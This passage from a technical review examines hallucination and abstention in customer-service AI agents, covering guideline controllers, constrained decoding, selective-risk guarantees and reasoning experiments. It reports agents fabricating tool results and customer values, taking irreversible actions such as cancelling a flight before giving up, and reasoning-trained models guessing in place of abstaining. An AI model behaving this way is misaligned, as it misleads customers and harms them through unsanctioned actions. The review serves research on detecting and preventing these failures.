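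A designer can make an action less likely instead of forbidding it. *Guideline Compliance in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents GuidedTOD, a system that uses a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current one. The steps are the actions in a company's guidelines, such as looking up an account or validating a purchase. The probabilities come from counting how often one action followed another in past conversations.

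A small language model trained on those conversations reads the dialogue and proposes several next actions. GuidedTOD then picks the action $C_i$ with the highest score:

$$\alpha \log P(C_i \mid X_t) + (1-\alpha)\log P(a_t \rightarrow C_i)$$

The first probability comes from the language model, given the conversation so far, $X_t$. The second is the chain's probability of moving from the last action, $a_t$, to $C_i$. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.9, so the language model's probability counts for much more than the chain's.

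Suppose the agent has just found a restaurant. The language model assigns a probability of 0.5 to searching for a taxi and 0.4 to booking a table. In past conversations, 1% of restaurant searches led directly to a taxi search and 60% to a booking. GuidedTOD combines these figures into a score of about −1.08 for the taxi search and −0.88 for the booking, so it books the table. A second, general-purpose language model then writes the reply, using the chosen action as a hint.

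Wen and colleagues tested the system on ABCD, a collection of more than 10,000 customer service dialogues between people, and on MultiWOZ:

| Measure | Without the chain | With the chain |
|---|---|---|
| ABCD, accuracy of predicted actions | 0.563 | 0.795 |
| ABCD, successful dialogues | 0.287 | 0.537 |
| MultiWOZ, accuracy of predicted actions | 0.763 | 0.837 |
| MultiWOZ, successful dialogues | 0.211 | 0.283 |

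The gain was larger on ABCD, which comes with explicit guidelines. For MultiWOZ, the researchers had to extract guidelines from the dialogues.

As written, the formula also rules out any step that never occurred in the past conversations, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This may explain much of the improvement. When Wen and colleagues cut the chain's weight from 0.1 to 0.02, accuracy on ABCD was still 0.757. A weight that small hardly affects the ranking of ordinary steps, but it still excludes steps with a probability of zero. Ruling out unseen steps can also exclude legitimate ones. For one of the ten types of request, about 11% of the steps in the test dialogues had no match in the training dialogues.

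Even with the chain, errors build up. On ABCD, accuracy was 87% for single actions but only 26% for sequences of four. The results are also weak evidence about hallucination, because the chain affects which action the agent takes, and the model that writes the reply can still make things up.

### The whole policy or one step at a time

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without a flow controller in 703 conversations with simulated customers. A language model generated procedures for a shop, a lender and a telecom company as maps of steps, and five call-centre workers checked them. The agent without the controller had the entire procedure in its prompt, with the branches written as if–then rules, along with all the tools. The agent with the controller was given one step at a time. For example, when the tool for assessing a loan applicant's risk returned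 "acceptable" or "high", a program used that value to select the next step instead of leaving the choice to the model.

A conversation scored zero if the agent left out a tool call, added one or made the calls in the wrong order. Otherwise, its score was the share of correct values in the calls. GPT-4o averaged 0.564 when given the whole procedure and 0.717 when the controller gave it one step at a time. The smaller GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.437 to 0.649, so it did better with the controller than GPT-4o did without it.

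For GPT-4o, almost the entire gain came from conversations in which something went wrong:

| Situation | Whole procedure | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer lacks a piece of information | 0.309 | 0.530 |

In one telecom conversation, the customer did not have their customer ID available. The agent given the whole procedure said this was no problem and offered to move on to other tasks, while the step-by-step agent explained that it could not verify the account without the ID. When everything worked, two weaker models also improved, Claude 3.5 Haiku from 0.234 to 0.504 and Llama 3.3 from 0.237 to 0.311, but GPT-4o-mini did not.

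The step-by-step agent still invented values. When one customer gave a credit score of 720, the agent said it had analysed a score of 700, the example in the tool's description. Agents of both designs did this, but the step-by-step agent did it less often. A controller can make sure that the credit check happens at the right moment. To make sure that the agent also checks the right number, the controller needs a further restriction, such as permitting only values that the customer or a tool has supplied.

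The benefit may be smaller elsewhere. The controller followed the same map that the researchers used to work out the correct tool calls, so it could not be wrong about the procedure. A company would have to draw its own map, and the agent would repeat any mistakes in it. The scoring also penalises help outside the map. The agent with the whole procedure was marked down for telling a customer about a local outage after a failed identity check, though the customer may well have found this useful. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may cope better with a long procedure. The researchers also work at Observe.AI, which uses the step-by-step design in its clients' call centres.

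### Whether strict formats harm reasoning

Critics argue that tight restrictions make a model reason worse. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models lost accuracy when they had to reason inside JSON, a machine-readable format made up of named fields. The company dottxt, which develops constrained decoding software, replied that the comparison was unfair because the two conditions used different prompts.

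Lee and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and let them answer freely, requested a format in the prompt, or also enforced that format with constrained decoding. Six open models averaged 61.5% correct with free answers, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when constrained decoding also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. Enforcement reduced accuracy slightly more but raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2%.

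Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, scored almost as well or better when asked to use a particular format. But when the software forced GPT-5.4-nano to write in XML, another machine-readable format, its mathematics score fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. This did not happen with JSON, which Lee and colleagues suspect its training had favoured. Operators should therefore rerun the tests when they change the model or the format.

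Nguyen and colleagues supported constrained decoding more strongly. With the same prompt and expected format, constrained models matched or beat unconstrained ones across the main tests. The most consistent gains came from limiting the content of the answer. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the software permitted only four-letter answers. Limits of this kind improved results by up to 17.4%. Restricting an agent to the times a tool has just returned also limits the content of its answer, so it may help for the same reason.

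The two papers agree that models should reason before they have to follow a format. When Qwen3.5-9B had to reason inside JSON, it averaged 77% on the four-letter task, and its score varied widely with the wording of the prompt. When it reasoned freely and a second model then put the answer into JSON, the average was 91.6% and the wording had little effect. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise attributes the harm to requiring structured output before models have finished reasoning, and reports that models with capacity to spare were unaffected. It warns that forcing a model to call a function without reasoning first can be catastrophic.

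Lee and colleagues had a model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call, which significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad first instead helped in 43 and hurt in 11. The second call roughly doubles the text the model has to produce, which can make customers wait longer.

*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), from the same group as Nguyen and colleagues, describes a method that needs only one call to the model. The model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token, and then the software starts enforcing the format. The output format was always valid, and the method added only 5 to 20 tokens. If the trigger can also appear in the reasoning, the constraint may start too early and cut the reasoning short. The researchers avoided this by using the model's normal end-of-text marker as the trigger.

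These experiments mostly used mathematics and logic puzzles, and Lee and colleagues caution against applying their results to tool calls, where the format carries part of the meaning. Li and colleagues found that a more detailed format could even improve decisions. When they specified the permitted decisions and the required contents of each answer, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 85.7% to 90.6% correct, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved. In a separate test, Claude was correct 86.9% of the time when asked to write its analysis before its decision, and 90.6% when the decision came first. Claude could already think before its visible answer in both conditions, so it may have had little to gain from more analysis inside the format.

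## Methods and guarantees for withholding uncertain answers

Restrictions on what an agent can say do not prevent selection errors. Abstention can prevent some of them because it withholds the answers most likely to be wrong, whatever the kind of error. This works only if those answers can be distinguished from the rest, and every answer withheld by mistake takes up a customer's or an employee's time.

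### Coverage and selective risk

Formally, a system that abstains is a pair of functions: a generator $G$, which writes an answer $G(x)$ to a request $x$, and a selection function $s$, which returns 1 to release that answer or 0 to withhold it:

$$S(x) = \begin{cases} G(x) & \text{if } s(x, G(x)) = 1 \\ \text{"I don't know"} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In this notation, coverage and selective risk, which is the share of released answers that are wrong, are

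$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{P}\{s = 1\}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \mathbb{P}\{G(x)\text{ is wrong} \mid s = 1\}$$

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 turns and would get 100 of them wrong. The selection function releases the 800 answers with the highest confidence and sends the rest to a person:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 776 | 24 | 800 |
| Sent to a person | 124 | 76 | 200 |

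Coverage is 80%, and the risk falls from 10% to 3%. But a person has to handle the 200 withheld turns, including 124 that the agent had answered correctly. If the selection function had picked 800 answers at random, about 80 would have been wrong and the risk would still be 10%. A perfect selection function would have released all 900 correct answers and no wrong ones.

A system can achieve a lower risk simply by answering less often. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should compare systems at the same coverage. This is easy with a separate selection function, because researchers can adjust its threshold to measure risk at different levels of coverage, but a model trained to abstain has only one answer rate. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a separate selector for the model Qwen3-14B raised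 coverage and lowered risk on a set of trivia questions, but the experiments did not establish reliable abstention on other datasets.

### Signals of confidence

The selection function needs a score that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv used a neural network's highest class probability for this purpose in 2017. The equivalent for a language model is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. This takes almost no computation, but it is crude. A model can give Prezzo's address in a dozen ways, which splits the probability among them, and a long answer scores lower than a short one even if both are right.

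Another signal is agreement among samples. The model answers the same question several times, and a second model checks whether the answers are consistent. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the same selection procedure released 78% of answers when it used agreement and 28% when it used token probability. The procedure could guarantee their chosen error rate only when it used agreement. The extra samples take time and money, though, and they don't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

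Researchers can also train a small classifier on a model's internal activations to predict when the model should abstain, as Nguyen and colleagues did. This requires access to those activations and usually new labelled data for each model.

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's stated confidence. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' ratings of their own success poorly separated successes from failures. Customers rarely see such ratings, but they see hedges such as "I think" or "might". In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether these hedges indicate wrong answers. They asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, they asked "Of which tribe was this chief?" without naming Geronimo.

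When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification 33.7% of the time and otherwise answered, and their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Across both versions, they hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones.

Researchers usually measure how well a signal separates wrong answers from right ones by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and hedging scored 0.56. By the study's figures, withholding every hedged answer would have left coverage at about 83% and lowered the error rate only from about 44% to 40%.

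The test conditions may have discouraged hedging. The prompt asked for concise answers, and the models ran with little or no reasoning. The raters also put "likely" in a weaker category that did not count as a hedge. The result fits the theory that training discourages "I don't know", although Sadi and colleagues did not test the cause. Whatever the cause, a customer who takes an unhedged sentence as a sign of accuracy will often be misled.

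### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

An operator could choose a threshold by trial and error, but a threshold that looks good on a few hundred past answers may have been lucky. In *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, Lee and colleagues allow for luck explicitly. The operator chooses a tolerable error rate $\varepsilon$ and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee will fail. The simplest version of the method then needs a calibration set, which is a collection of $N$ answers that people have marked right or wrong:

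1. Sort the answers by confidence score and take the middle score as a trial threshold.
2. Count the answers at or above the threshold ($n$) and the errors among them ($k$).
3. Calculate an upper bound $U$ on the true error rate of such answers.
4. If $U$ is no higher than $\varepsilon$, try a lower threshold, which would release more answers. Otherwise, try a higher one.
5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time.

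The bound comes from the binomial distribution:

$$U(k; n, \delta') = \inf\{\theta : F(k; n, \theta) \le \delta'\}, \qquad \delta' = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 N \rceil}$$

$F(k; n, \theta)$ is the probability of seeing at most $k$ errors in $n$ answers if the true error rate is $\theta$. If the true rate were above $U$, the probability of seeing so few errors would be below $\delta'$. The search tries about $\log_2 N$ thresholds, and any of them could look good by chance, so the method divides $\delta$ among them.

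Suppose the 1,000 turns in the earlier example are the calibration set and $\delta$ is 2%. The search takes ten steps, so $\delta'$ is 0.2%. With 24 errors in 800 answers, the observed risk is 3%, but $U$ is about 5.2%, so the operator can only guarantee a risk of at most 5.2%. To guarantee 3% at the same coverage, the agent could make no more than about ten errors in the 800 answers. If it makes more, the operator has to raise the threshold and send more turns to people.

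The resulting guarantee is

$$\mathbb{P}\{\text{selective risk} \le \hat{U}\} \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $\hat{U}$ is the bound at the chosen threshold and the probability is over the random choice of calibration set. If no threshold meets the target, the full version of the method returns the lowest bound it found, so the operator has to check $\hat{U}$ rather than assume success. The guarantee doesn't require a good confidence score. With a poor one, the method just releases fewer answers or reports a higher bound. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar rule that also works with any uncertainty score.

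### Deciding which answers count as correct

The calibration set requires a definition of "wrong", which is hard to write when the answers are sentences. If the reference answer is "Thomas Andrew Felton plays Draco Malfoy in the Harry Potter movies", a program that looks for an exact match will reject an answer that calls the actor Tom Felton. Lee and colleagues use textual entailment instead. They count an answer as correct if it entails the reference answer, meaning that the reference answer must be true whenever the given answer is.

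They hand-labelled 4,595 answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and 7,374 from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. To reduce hand-labelling, their full method also uses an entailment classifier to label 10,000 more answers, and it corrects for the classifier's mistakes. The true error rate is the share of answers the classifier marks wrong, plus the share that are wrong but marked right, minus the share that are right but marked wrong. They use the hand-labelled answers to bound the last two shares.

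With a target of 25% and 98% confidence, the results on held-out questions were:

| Model | Error rate of released answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 15.9% | 73.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | 6.9% | 31.7% |

Both error rates are below the target, as guaranteed. For Alpaca-7B, the method was far too cautious. It withheld two thirds of the answers, even though the target allowed more than three times as many errors as the model made. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may need tightening. A company would want a much stricter target than one wrong answer in four, which would reduce coverage further.

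Entailment doesn't penalize invented additions to a correct answer, which matters more for a customer service agent than for a quiz. "Prezzo is at 21–24 Northampton Road and has free parking" entails the correct address, so it counts as correct even if the parking is invented. Unsupported additions were the most common kind of hallucination that Ivanov and colleagues found in replies to tool results. The labels can also be lenient. In one of the paper's examples, the reference gives a film's full release date, and the answer gives only the year and gets the title wrong, but the label is "correct".

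The guarantee holds for any yes-or-no label, so an operator can use a stricter one that counts an answer as wrong if any statement in it lacks support in the grounding sources. The guarantee then covers hallucination directly, but labelling takes longer.

### Stopping a reply midway

A long reply may be accurate except for one invented detail near the end, and withholding the whole reply wastes the accurate part. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) checks the reply while the model is writing it. For every eight tokens, it computes a score from the model's attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. The reply stops the first time the score falls below a threshold, and the customer receives only the text before that point.

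Coverage now means either the share of replies that customers receive whole or the average share of each reply's tokens that they receive. Selective risk is the hallucinated share of the text they receive. When Llama-2-13B answered questions about retrieved passages, the monitor reduced the hallucination rate by more than 43% while delivering 90% of the tokens. Customers would have received 73% of the replies whole and the rest cut short.

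That example comes from the model and task on which the monitor worked best. The task closest to customer service was describing a business from its database record, where a typical hallucination is an attribute that the record does not contain. The monitor's improvement over token probability on that task was fairly small, with an average AUROC across the six models tested of about 0.66, compared with about 0.60. The improvement was larger on the passage questions, where the averages were about 0.76 for the monitor and 0.58 for token probability.

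The monitor had not been trained on the model it was judging, so an operator could switch models without labelling new data. It slowed generation by less than 8%. But it needs the model's attention maps, which commercial APIs do not normally provide, and it was tested only on models with up to 13 billion parameters.

Stopping a reply midway can also create a false statement. "You can cancel free of charge" is misleading if the agent stops before "until noon on Thursday". The agent therefore needs a way to withdraw or finish the sentence, which is harder on the telephone because the customer has already heard the first half.

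### Asking about doubtful slots

A task-oriented system can apply the same idea to individual slots. *Know Your Mistakes* (Dey, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds a classifier to three open models that track the dialogue state. The classifier estimates the probability that each of the 30 slots in MultiWOZ belongs in the state. The model has probably invented a value if it fills a slot with a low probability, and has probably missed one if it leaves out a slot with a high probability.

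In one dialogue, a customer asked for a moderately priced place to stay, and the model also recorded a request for an expensive restaurant. The classifier gave the restaurant slot a probability of 0.02, so the system removed it.

The main measure is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns in which the entire dialogue state is right. For the Llama model, the results were:

| Version | Joint goal accuracy | Turns with an invented slot | Turns with a missed slot |
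|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.34% | 12.17% | 23.72% |
| Trained with the classifier | 67.13% | 13.17% | 18.28% |
| With automatic correction as well | 70.51% | 12.83% | 14.44% |

When the system asked a simulated customer to confirm the doubtful slots instead of correcting them itself, accuracy was 70.78%. Almost all of the improvement came from finding missed slots. The share of turns with an invented slot did not fall, because the system chose its thresholds to maximise overall accuracy, and adding missed slots sometimes introduces wrong ones. For example, after the agent mentioned a train from Cambridge, the system added Cambridge as the customer's departure point, which made a correct state wrong.

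With a different threshold, where the system removed every slot with a probability below 0.3 and added none, the share of turns with an invented slot fell from 13.17% to 8.24%, but the share with a missed slot rose to 22.86%. An operator may well prefer this tradeoff, because a missed slot often leads only to an extra question, while an invented one can lead to a wrong booking.

Dey and colleagues expect real customers to be better than a simulated one at confirming slots, because real customers know what they want. However, each question takes up a turn, and the customer can correct only the slots that the classifier flags. Even with confirmation, the dialogue state was wrong in 29% of turns.

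### Deciding before the agent acts

Agents need to withhold uncertain actions as well as uncertain replies, because withholding a reply doesn't undo a cancelled flight. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents refrain from acting when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should go ahead in one but refuse or ask in the other, for instance because a required detail is missing, a tool fails or two records conflict. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

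The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 of the models scored below 50%. Some agents took an irreversible step before announcing that they could not continue. In the flight example, the agent cancels the booking, finds no suitable replacement and tells the customer, who now has no flight. A check on the final message would not catch this, because the message is accurate. To prevent the harm, the selection function has to run before every tool call that changes data.

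Liu and colleagues also found that the ability to abstain was largely independent of the ability to complete tasks, so a company can't assume that a more capable model will abstain when it should.

Some designs leave only part of the decision to the model. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer service system in which signals from the conversation can indicate a possible handover, but fixed rules determine whether it happens. The rules use a running record of clarifications and requests for a person, so a single keyword does not trigger a handover.

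When a customer with two active orders asks to cancel one, *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes that the agent ask a human colleague a short question with fixed options, then continue with the answer. If the colleague doesn't reply in time, the agent uses a default. That default should be to wait or ask the customer, because cancelling either order would be a guess. The protocol also treats a rising abstention rate as a warning sign, because it may point to a missing tool or an unclear policy.

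### Guarantees in a live service

The guarantee for a threshold assumes that the calibration answers and all future ones are independent draws from the same source, but turns in the same conversation are not independent. If the agent mistakes the customer's hotel for a restaurant in the second turn, the next five turns may all be wrong for the same reason. A thousand turns from a hundred conversations contain less information than a thousand unrelated questions, so the calculated bound may be too low. An operator can avoid this by taking one random turn from each conversation, or by labelling whole conversations as right or wrong.

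Customers also care about the whole conversation more than the average turn. If each released answer has a 3% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in ten turns is

$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 26\%$$

If errors come in clusters, fewer conversations are affected. In the extreme case where all ten turns are right or wrong together, 3% of conversations contain an error. If errors are independent, keeping that share at 3% requires a risk per turn of about 0.3%. Guaranteeing that limit with 98% confidence takes about 1,300 released answers with no errors, even for a threshold fixed in advance.

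Errors can also be concentrated in one type of question even when the average risk is low. The 24 errors among 800 released answers might consist of 12 in 760 routine questions and 12 in 40 refund disputes. The risk would then be 1.6% for the routine questions and 30% for the disputes, although the overall guarantee would still hold. A separate threshold for refunds would fix this, but it requires enough labelled refund conversations.

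An agent's risk can also change over time. When a company rewrites its returns policy, answers that were right last month can become wrong, and the old labels no longer reflect how often the agent errs. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, do not assume a fixed data source and keep adjusting the threshold using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the system releases an answer with a confidence of 0.7, it would also have released it at every threshold up to 0.7, so one rating counts for or against all of those thresholds.

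The method's guarantee allows the average risk to exceed the target by at most an amount inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds reduces the possible excess tenfold. The method kept the risk under control in tests with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1, including tests on simulated dialogues and on questions whose type changed partway through. But the guarantee covers only the average over the whole period, so risk can still be high for a while after a policy change.

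It also depends on accurate ratings. A customer who is told that a refund is on its way will probably press thumbs-up, even if the agent hasn't issued it.

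## Experiments on chain-of-thought and structured reasoning

Besides withholding answers that are likely to be wrong, designers try to prevent errors by having the model reason before it replies, through either chain of thought or structured reasoning. Reasoning helps with some service tasks. For example, it more than doubled GPT-5.2's success rate on the banking tasks in τ³-bench. But in other experiments, models that reasoned more were more likely to invent a tool or to answer a question that had no answer.

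### How reasoning can help or harm

A language model bases each token on everything before it, including its own reasoning. Suppose the policy document requires an explicit yes before any booking, and a customer says that Friday at Prezzo sounds nice. By then the rule may be thousands of words back in the model's input. If the model first writes out the rule and notes that the customer has not yet agreed to a booking, both points come right before the reply. Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz (2025), in *Attentive Reasoning Queries*, argue that this should help, because models recall text better when it is near the end of their input.

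A model can also use reasoning to work out what the customer wants before it picks an action. Baidu's telephone agent does this, and Zhang and colleagues also tested the agent without the reasoning step.

The same mechanism can do harm. If the customer has named no time, the model may write that most people eat at about seven, treat seven as settled two sentences later, and book a table for that time. The booking is then consistent with the model's reasoning, but none of its grounding sources support it.

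In the notation used earlier for constrained decoding, the chance of the right reply $Y^*$ to a prompt $x$ is an average over all the reasoning $R$ that the model might write:

$$P(Y^* \mid x) = \sum_R P(R \mid x)\,P(Y^* \mid x, R)$$

A hypothetical model replies correctly 70% of the time without reasoning. When it reasons, 80% of its chains of thought restate the right rule and lead to a correct reply 95% of the time, while the other 20% contain an invented premise and lead to a correct reply 10% of the time. Reasoning therefore raises its accuracy to 78%. If 40% of the chains contained an invented premise, accuracy would fall to 61%, which is worse than without reasoning. The risk is probably greatest when a necessary fact is missing, because almost any premise that leads to a definite answer then has to be invented.

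### A fixed series of questions

Karov and colleagues work at Emcie, which develops Parlant, an open-source framework for customer service agents. Companies using Parlant write their rules as guidelines of the form "when X, then Y". One module selects the guidelines that apply at the current point in the conversation, another selects which tools to run, and a third writes the message.

An agent can't pick guidelines by matching conditions alone. It should follow a guideline to offer a two-for-one deal to anyone who orders a pizza only once, but it has to follow a guideline against recommending pineapple to the same customers throughout the order.

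Attentive Reasoning Queries guide such decisions with a JSON schema. The field names are the questions, and the model fills in the answers in order. One of the paper's examples is a guideline to check the stock when a client asks for a drink. The table simplifies its fields and adds invented answers for a customer who asked about cola earlier and now wants lemonade:

| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Condition | A client asks for a drink |
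| Does the condition apply, and why? | Yes, the customer has just asked for lemonade |
| Action | Check if the drink is available in stock |
| Has the agent already done this? | Yes, for cola |
| Is there something new in the current request? | Yes, a different drink |
| Should the agent do it again? | Yes |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 9 |

A guideline takes effect if its score is at least 6.

The questions for the final message deal directly with hallucination. The model states what the customer needs, which of those needs it has information about, and whether it should tell the customer it can't help with the rest. It then writes a draft and, for every fact and service in it, names a source and marks whether that source is in the prompt. If any source is not in the prompt, the model has to revise the draft, up to five times. An offer of free parking at Prezzo would therefore need a source, but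 the model names the sources itself, so it can invent one.

To test the method, Karov and colleagues wrote 87 scenarios. In 22 of them the model only had to pick the right guidelines, and the other 65 tested the whole agent. They ran GPT-4o on each scenario five times under each condition, and relied mainly on a language model to judge the replies:

| Condition | Picking guidelines | Whole agent | All scenarios |
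|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 70.4% | 85.3% | 81.5% |
| Chain of thought | 80.9% | 87.8% | 86.1% |
| Structured questions | 84.2% | 92.2% | 90.2% |

Free reasoning accounted for most of the improvement in picking guidelines, and the fixed questions for most of the improvement in the whole agent. According to Karov and colleagues, the scenarios that only the structured version passed mostly tested whether the agent would correctly decide whether to repeat an earlier action, or whether it would offer a fact or service it had no basis for. The published percentages combine all types of scenarios, so they don't show how much hallucination fell.

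The average cost in output tokens varied by module:

| Module | No reasoning | Chain of thought | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking guidelines | 48 | 405 | 289 |
| Choosing tools | 68 | 180 | 550 |
| Writing the message | 54 | 330 | 596 |

In guideline selection, which needs only short answers, the structured questions used fewer tokens than chain of thought. But if each module runs once, a full reply takes 170 tokens with neither method, 915 with chain of thought, and 1,435 (over 50% more) with the structured questions.

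The advantage of structured questions over chain of thought is small for a set of this size. It amounts to about 18 of 435 runs, and since every scenario ran five times, as few as four scenarios could account for all of it. The setup also favoured the structured questions. All the prompts contained worked examples, but the chain-of-thought examples showed only the final response, without any reasoning, while the structured examples had every question filled in. The structured version's message questions also made the model check and revise its draft, and some of the gain may come from that check rather than from the structure.

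Karov and colleagues built the framework, the questions and the scenarios. They tried to keep the questions general, and they call for larger tests on conversations they did not use to develop them. Until someone runs such tests, the results are stronger evidence that some form of reasoning helps this kind of agent than that fixed questions work better than a well-prompted chain of thought.

### Tool hallucination after training to reason

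*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tests how agents handle requests they can only decline. Each request requires one of 296 tools, such as one that returns a restaurant's address. In one test, the user asks for the tool by name, but the agent has no tools. In the other, the agent has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The agent passes if it admits that it lacks the right tool. It fails if it claims to use the missing tool, misuses the irrelevant one or simply answers the question. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, judged the responses.

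One request was to find the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". This model had not been specially trained in reasoning, so the fault can occur without such training.

To see what such training adds, Yin and colleagues trained two versions of the same model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so makes the behaviour that led to them more common. One version learned to call tools directly, while the other had to write out its reasoning first. The tasks, rewards and settings were otherwise the same.

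| Version | Hallucinates with no tool | Hallucinates with an irrelevant tool | Score on tasks with the right tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

After the training, the model's scores on two instruction-following tests fell by less than 3 points, and its success on a separate test of multi-turn tool use rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, so the training had not simply damaged the model.

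Yin and colleagues conclude that the rise is most closely associated with the reasoning step itself. But the version with reasoning also learned its tasks far better, so it may have learned more of whatever the training rewarded. Every task came with the tools it needed, so declining never earned a reward. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train a version without reasoning until it also scored 0.45.

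Training on school mathematics, with no tools involved, also raised both hallucination rates, so a simple habit of calling tools cannot be the whole cause. However, the mathematics problems all have answers too.

Comparisons between existing models avoid the difference in training success, at least where one model can switch its reasoning on and off, as Qwen3 can. The DeepSeek and Kimi rows instead compare an ordinary model with a reasoning model from the same family:

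| Model | No tool, without reasoning | No tool, with reasoning | Irrelevant tool, without reasoning | Irrelevant tool, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek, 671 billion parameters | 10.8% | 17.6% | 33.8% | 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion parameters | 1.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 21.3% |

The rate rises every time, but by much less than the jump from 34.8% to 90.2%. For Qwen3-8B with no tool, the difference is about four requests out of 296. The largest increases come from small open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and an operator should not expect them from a large current model. The case with an irrelevant tool is more worrying because a real agent nearly always has some tools, and even Kimi K2, when reasoning, failed on about a fifth of the requests in that case.

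Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the model trained with reasoning, and neither worked well. Adding a line to the prompt that forbade any tool not explicitly provided lowered the no-tool rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. They then trained the model further on pairs of responses, where the preferred response called the tool if it was available and otherwise said that it was missing. This lowered the rate to 55.8%, still well above the original 34.8%. It also reduced the score on ordinary tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34, erasing about half of the gain from the first training.

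They call this trade-off fundamental, but they tested only two remedies on one model, which is too little evidence to show that it is. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a model during training for asking useful questions, and this improved both its questions and its success at the tasks.

Evidence for a cause inside the model is also inconclusive. After mathematics training, the similarity between the model's internal activity before and after training stayed above 0.9 on mathematics problems, where 1 means identical, but fell below 0.75 on tool requests in some early and middle layers. Yin and colleagues suggest that learning to reason disturbs the parts of the network that handle tools. But when they trained on tool tasks instead, activity changed by similar amounts for tool and mathematics inputs, which a disturbance specific to tools can't explain.

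### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

The same weakness appears when models answer plain questions without tools. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give at the prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model can abstain by asking for the weight, pointing out that it is missing or answering "I don't know".

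In their main comparison, Kirichenko and colleagues tested two reasoning models, s1.1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, against the ordinary models they were made from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when they should have. They also did worse on mathematics and science questions from which the researchers had removed necessary information, although training had made them better at answerable questions of the same kind. Often they made up the missing information and then solved the problem.

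Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but the model abstained no more often on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed, so the pattern may not hold for every reasoning model.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Training on example answers, and then on preference data (pairs of responses with one marked as better), mostly increased abstention, except on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced abstention. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that such rewards encourage guessing. It also suggests that part of the decline in abstention comes from what developers reward when they train a model to reason, not from reasoning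 itself.

A system prompt that described the situations in which to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing much needless abstention. Yin and colleagues' one-line ban on using missing tools helped far less, but they tested it on a model that had been trained much further towards acting.

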